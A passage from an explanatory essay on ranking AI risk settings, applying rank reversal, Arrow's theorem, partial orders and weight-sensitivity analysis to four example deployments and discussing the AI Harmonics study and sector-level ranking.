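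The numbers assigned to verbal answers can also change a ranking. NASA asked astronauts which of 20 features mattered most in a planned station near the moon. In its manual, "more important" counted as 2. Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the ranking for six of these features using different numbers. Removing rubbish ranked above having a table when "more important" counted as 2 or 3, but below it when the value was 4 or more. Taking a geometric mean of the comparisons avoids this particular reversal.

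*Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) reports some type of rank reversal in virtually every method of this family. Ranking by expected harm avoids the reversals caused by adding options, because each setting's figure depends only on its own probability and severity.

### Arrow's theorem for criteria

Someone who distrusts the figures might prefer to use only the order of the settings on each criterion:

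| Criterion | Order, worst first |
|---|---|
| Frequency | A, B, C, D |
| Severity | D, B, C, A |
| Speed of onset | C, then A and D tied, then B |

One could compare the settings in pairs and rank whichever is worse on most criteria higher. A is worse than B on frequency and speed, B is worse than C on frequency and severity, and C is worse than A on severity and speed. A therefore ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, so there is no consistent overall ranking. Adding reversibility as a fourth criterion doesn't help, because A then ties with B and B ties with C, but C still ranks above A.

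Such circles also occur with real data. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, compared language models by accuracy, speed and length of output on a test covering 57 subjects, and found circles in 51 of them. In logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two criteria to one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which can be restated for criteria:

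- The method works for any combination of orders that the criteria might supply.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If every criterion places X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single criterion always overrides the others.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria order those two.

With three or more options, no method that uses only orders can meet all five conditions. Majority voting breaks the second. Ranking by severity first and using the other criteria only to break ties breaks the fourth. Averaging each option's positions breaks the fifth, as Gordienko and colleagues show. When they added a model to a list of 15, two models already on the list changed places. They found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects.

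The first condition may not suit criteria. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a criterion, unlike a voter, can rank options in only one way. A nuclear war will always rank above a trading loss on severity. Her objection is a good one when the facts are known, but analysts are often unsure of them, and a method should still work if a better estimate changes the order. Gordienko and colleagues also reject the condition for their own data, because real criteria follow patterns. Majority voting always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, but did so in about 81 percent of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Risk criteria are probably more like the second group, since severe failures tend to be rare.

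The theorem no longer applies if the criteria supply more than orders. D's failures are 250,000 times as severe as B's, while B's are 200,000 times as frequent as D's. An analyst can use those figures to compare the two gaps, and D ranks slightly higher. With orders alone, the two gaps would count equally, whatever their size.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains even with numerical scores if scores on different scales cannot be compared. A speed score of 70 and a severity score of 40 are of little use together if nobody knows how many points of speed make up for one point of severity. Expected harm fixes the trade-off between probability and harm, because halving the probability exactly offsets doubling the harm. The harm unit fixes how many dollars count as much as one death.

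Using the same grades for every criterion is another way to avoid the impossibility. If "high" means the same level of concern on every criterion, an analyst can rank settings by their middle grades without breaking any of the conditions. But that is a demanding assumption, and a similar impossibility holds if the thresholds for "high" differ too much between criteria.

### Leaving some pairs unordered

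An analyst can also rank only the pairs that the evidence settles, instead of producing a complete order. The simplest method is to check for dominance, but none of the test settings dominates another on the four original criteria. But the analyst can reasonably combine frequency and severity into expected harm, and the main remaining disagreement is then whether reversed harm counts.

| Setting | Expected harm a year, all harm | Expected harm a year, permanent only |
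|---|---|---|
| A. Trading agent | 50 | 5 |
| B. Benefits-scoring system | 80 | 60 |
| C. Air-defence system | 15 | 15 |
| D. Nuclear early warning | 100 | 100 |

D now dominates the other three, and B dominates A and C. Only A and C remain unordered, because A causes more total harm but C causes more permanent harm. A ranks above C if a reversed harm is given more than about 22 percent of the weight of a permanent one. People who disagree about that weight can still agree on five of the six pairs.

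*Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), a survey of such partial rankings, points out that they need neither weights nor a conversion of ordinal scores into numbers. Analysts often draw them as a Hasse diagram, in which lines run down from each item to those ranked directly below it. Here D would be at the top, with a line down to B and lines from B down to A and C.

The diagram changes if it also has to reflect uncertainty about D. Nobody knows the yearly probability of nuclear war, so D could rank above or below any of the others. Only two pairs then remain in order, B above A and B above C, but neither depends on a guess about that probability.

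When majority votes form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from a public collection. Majority voting gave a complete ranking on 40 and a clear winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full list. The shortlist would not help with the three rankings of the four test settings, because it would contain all four.

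Dominance also works differently in ranking risks than in choosing a policy. The British guidance lets officials drop an option that is worst on every criterion, because they would never choose it. But a setting that ranks below another on every criterion can still do serious harm, so it should stay on the list.

### A test across all weights

If people can't agree on weights, an analyst can try all of them and count how often each setting comes first. In the British guidance's example, the top two options swap places when one criterion's weight rises from 50 to 60 percent and two others fall by five points each.

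*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes a systematic way to test how the weights affect a ranking, using a method that dates from 1998. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the options with each set, and records how often each option takes each position. For each option, it also averages the weights that put it first, to show what someone would have to value to rank it there.

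With only two criteria, the shares can be worked out exactly. Suppose the score is:

severity^w × frequency^(1 − w)

At w = 0.5 this gives the same order as expected harm. At w = 1 only severity counts, and at w = 0 only frequency does. Multiplying the criteria avoids the problem of scale ranges. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the positions are:

| Setting | First | Second | Third | Last |
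|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Trading agent | 44% | 5% | 19% | 32% |
| B. Benefits-scoring system | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| C. Air-defence system | 0% | 0% | 78% | 22% |
| D. Nuclear early warning | 50% | 1% | 3% | 46% |

B is rarely first, but it is never lower than second. D is nearly always at the top or the bottom, as it was in the comparison of methods. An official who had to pick one setting to examine without settling on weights could make a good case for the benefits office.

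However, some of these weights are hard to defend. If w is below 0.5, an accident that kills ten people once every ten years counts as less bad than one death every year, although both cause the same number of deaths. If w is between 0.5 and 1, D is always first and B always second, and only the order of A and C varies. Even if the probability of war were one in 100 million, D would still rank first for 85 percent of the weights in this narrower range. The shares therefore depend on which weights the analyst allows, and an analyst who reports the shares should explain why they excluded the other weights.

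### AI Harmonics

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to rank types of AI harm using the order of severity rather than numerical severity scores. They argue that severity figures for AI incidents are often arbitrary, but that people can usually agree which of two harms is worse. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents from a public repository, each recording the type of harm and which of nine groups it affected. They then ordered the groups by severity, with artists at the bottom, workers in the middle and the general public at the top. They describe this order as illustrative.

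Each type of harm gets a score between 0 and 1, which is higher if more of its annotations concern groups near the top. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85. Physical harm and psychological harm came next at 0.73 each, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51.

Vei and colleagues' formula treats the affected groups as evenly spaced, although they say that only the order of the groups matters, not the distances between them. The formula reduces to taking the average position of the affected groups, subtracting a half, and dividing the result by nine. A type of harm that falls half on artists and half on the general public therefore gets the same score as one that falls entirely on workers, which would be right only if workers were exactly halfway between the other two.

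The score also leaves out how many incidents there were and how badly each one hurt people. If each test setting were a type of harm, C and D would tie for first because both kill members of the general public, even though one causes 150 deaths and the other 100 million. B would come third because it affects vulnerable groups, and A would come last.

Vei and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on their order of groups. It hardly changed after up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But when they allowed any order, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Their illustrative order puts that score near the top of the range. The ranking is therefore stable only if people mostly agree about whose harm is worst.

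### Whether "military" can be ranked

Several of the methods treat military AI as a single category. NVIDIA's preliminary rating places defence above health care and finance, and the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. But C and D, both military, are at opposite ends of the order by expected harm, with both civilian settings between them.

The average of the two military systems would be 57.5 units a year, which would rank "military" between the trading agent and the benefits office but describe neither military system. The average would also fall if the army started using AI to draft letters in a thousand offices, even though its missiles would be just as dangerous. Rating the category by its worst member instead would rate everything in it, including the letter drafting, as dangerous as D.

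A total makes more sense, but it depends on the number of systems. One battery like C has an expected harm of 15 units a year, so seven have 105, slightly more than D. A country with many batteries and no nuclear weapons might have a higher military total than one with a few batteries and a nuclear warning system.

Finance also includes both trading agents and chatbots that explain bank charges. To rank a sector, somebody must first list its uses, count them and choose whether to rank it by the total or the worst case. A setting is easier to rank because its definition specifies what the system does, where it runs and what powers it has.
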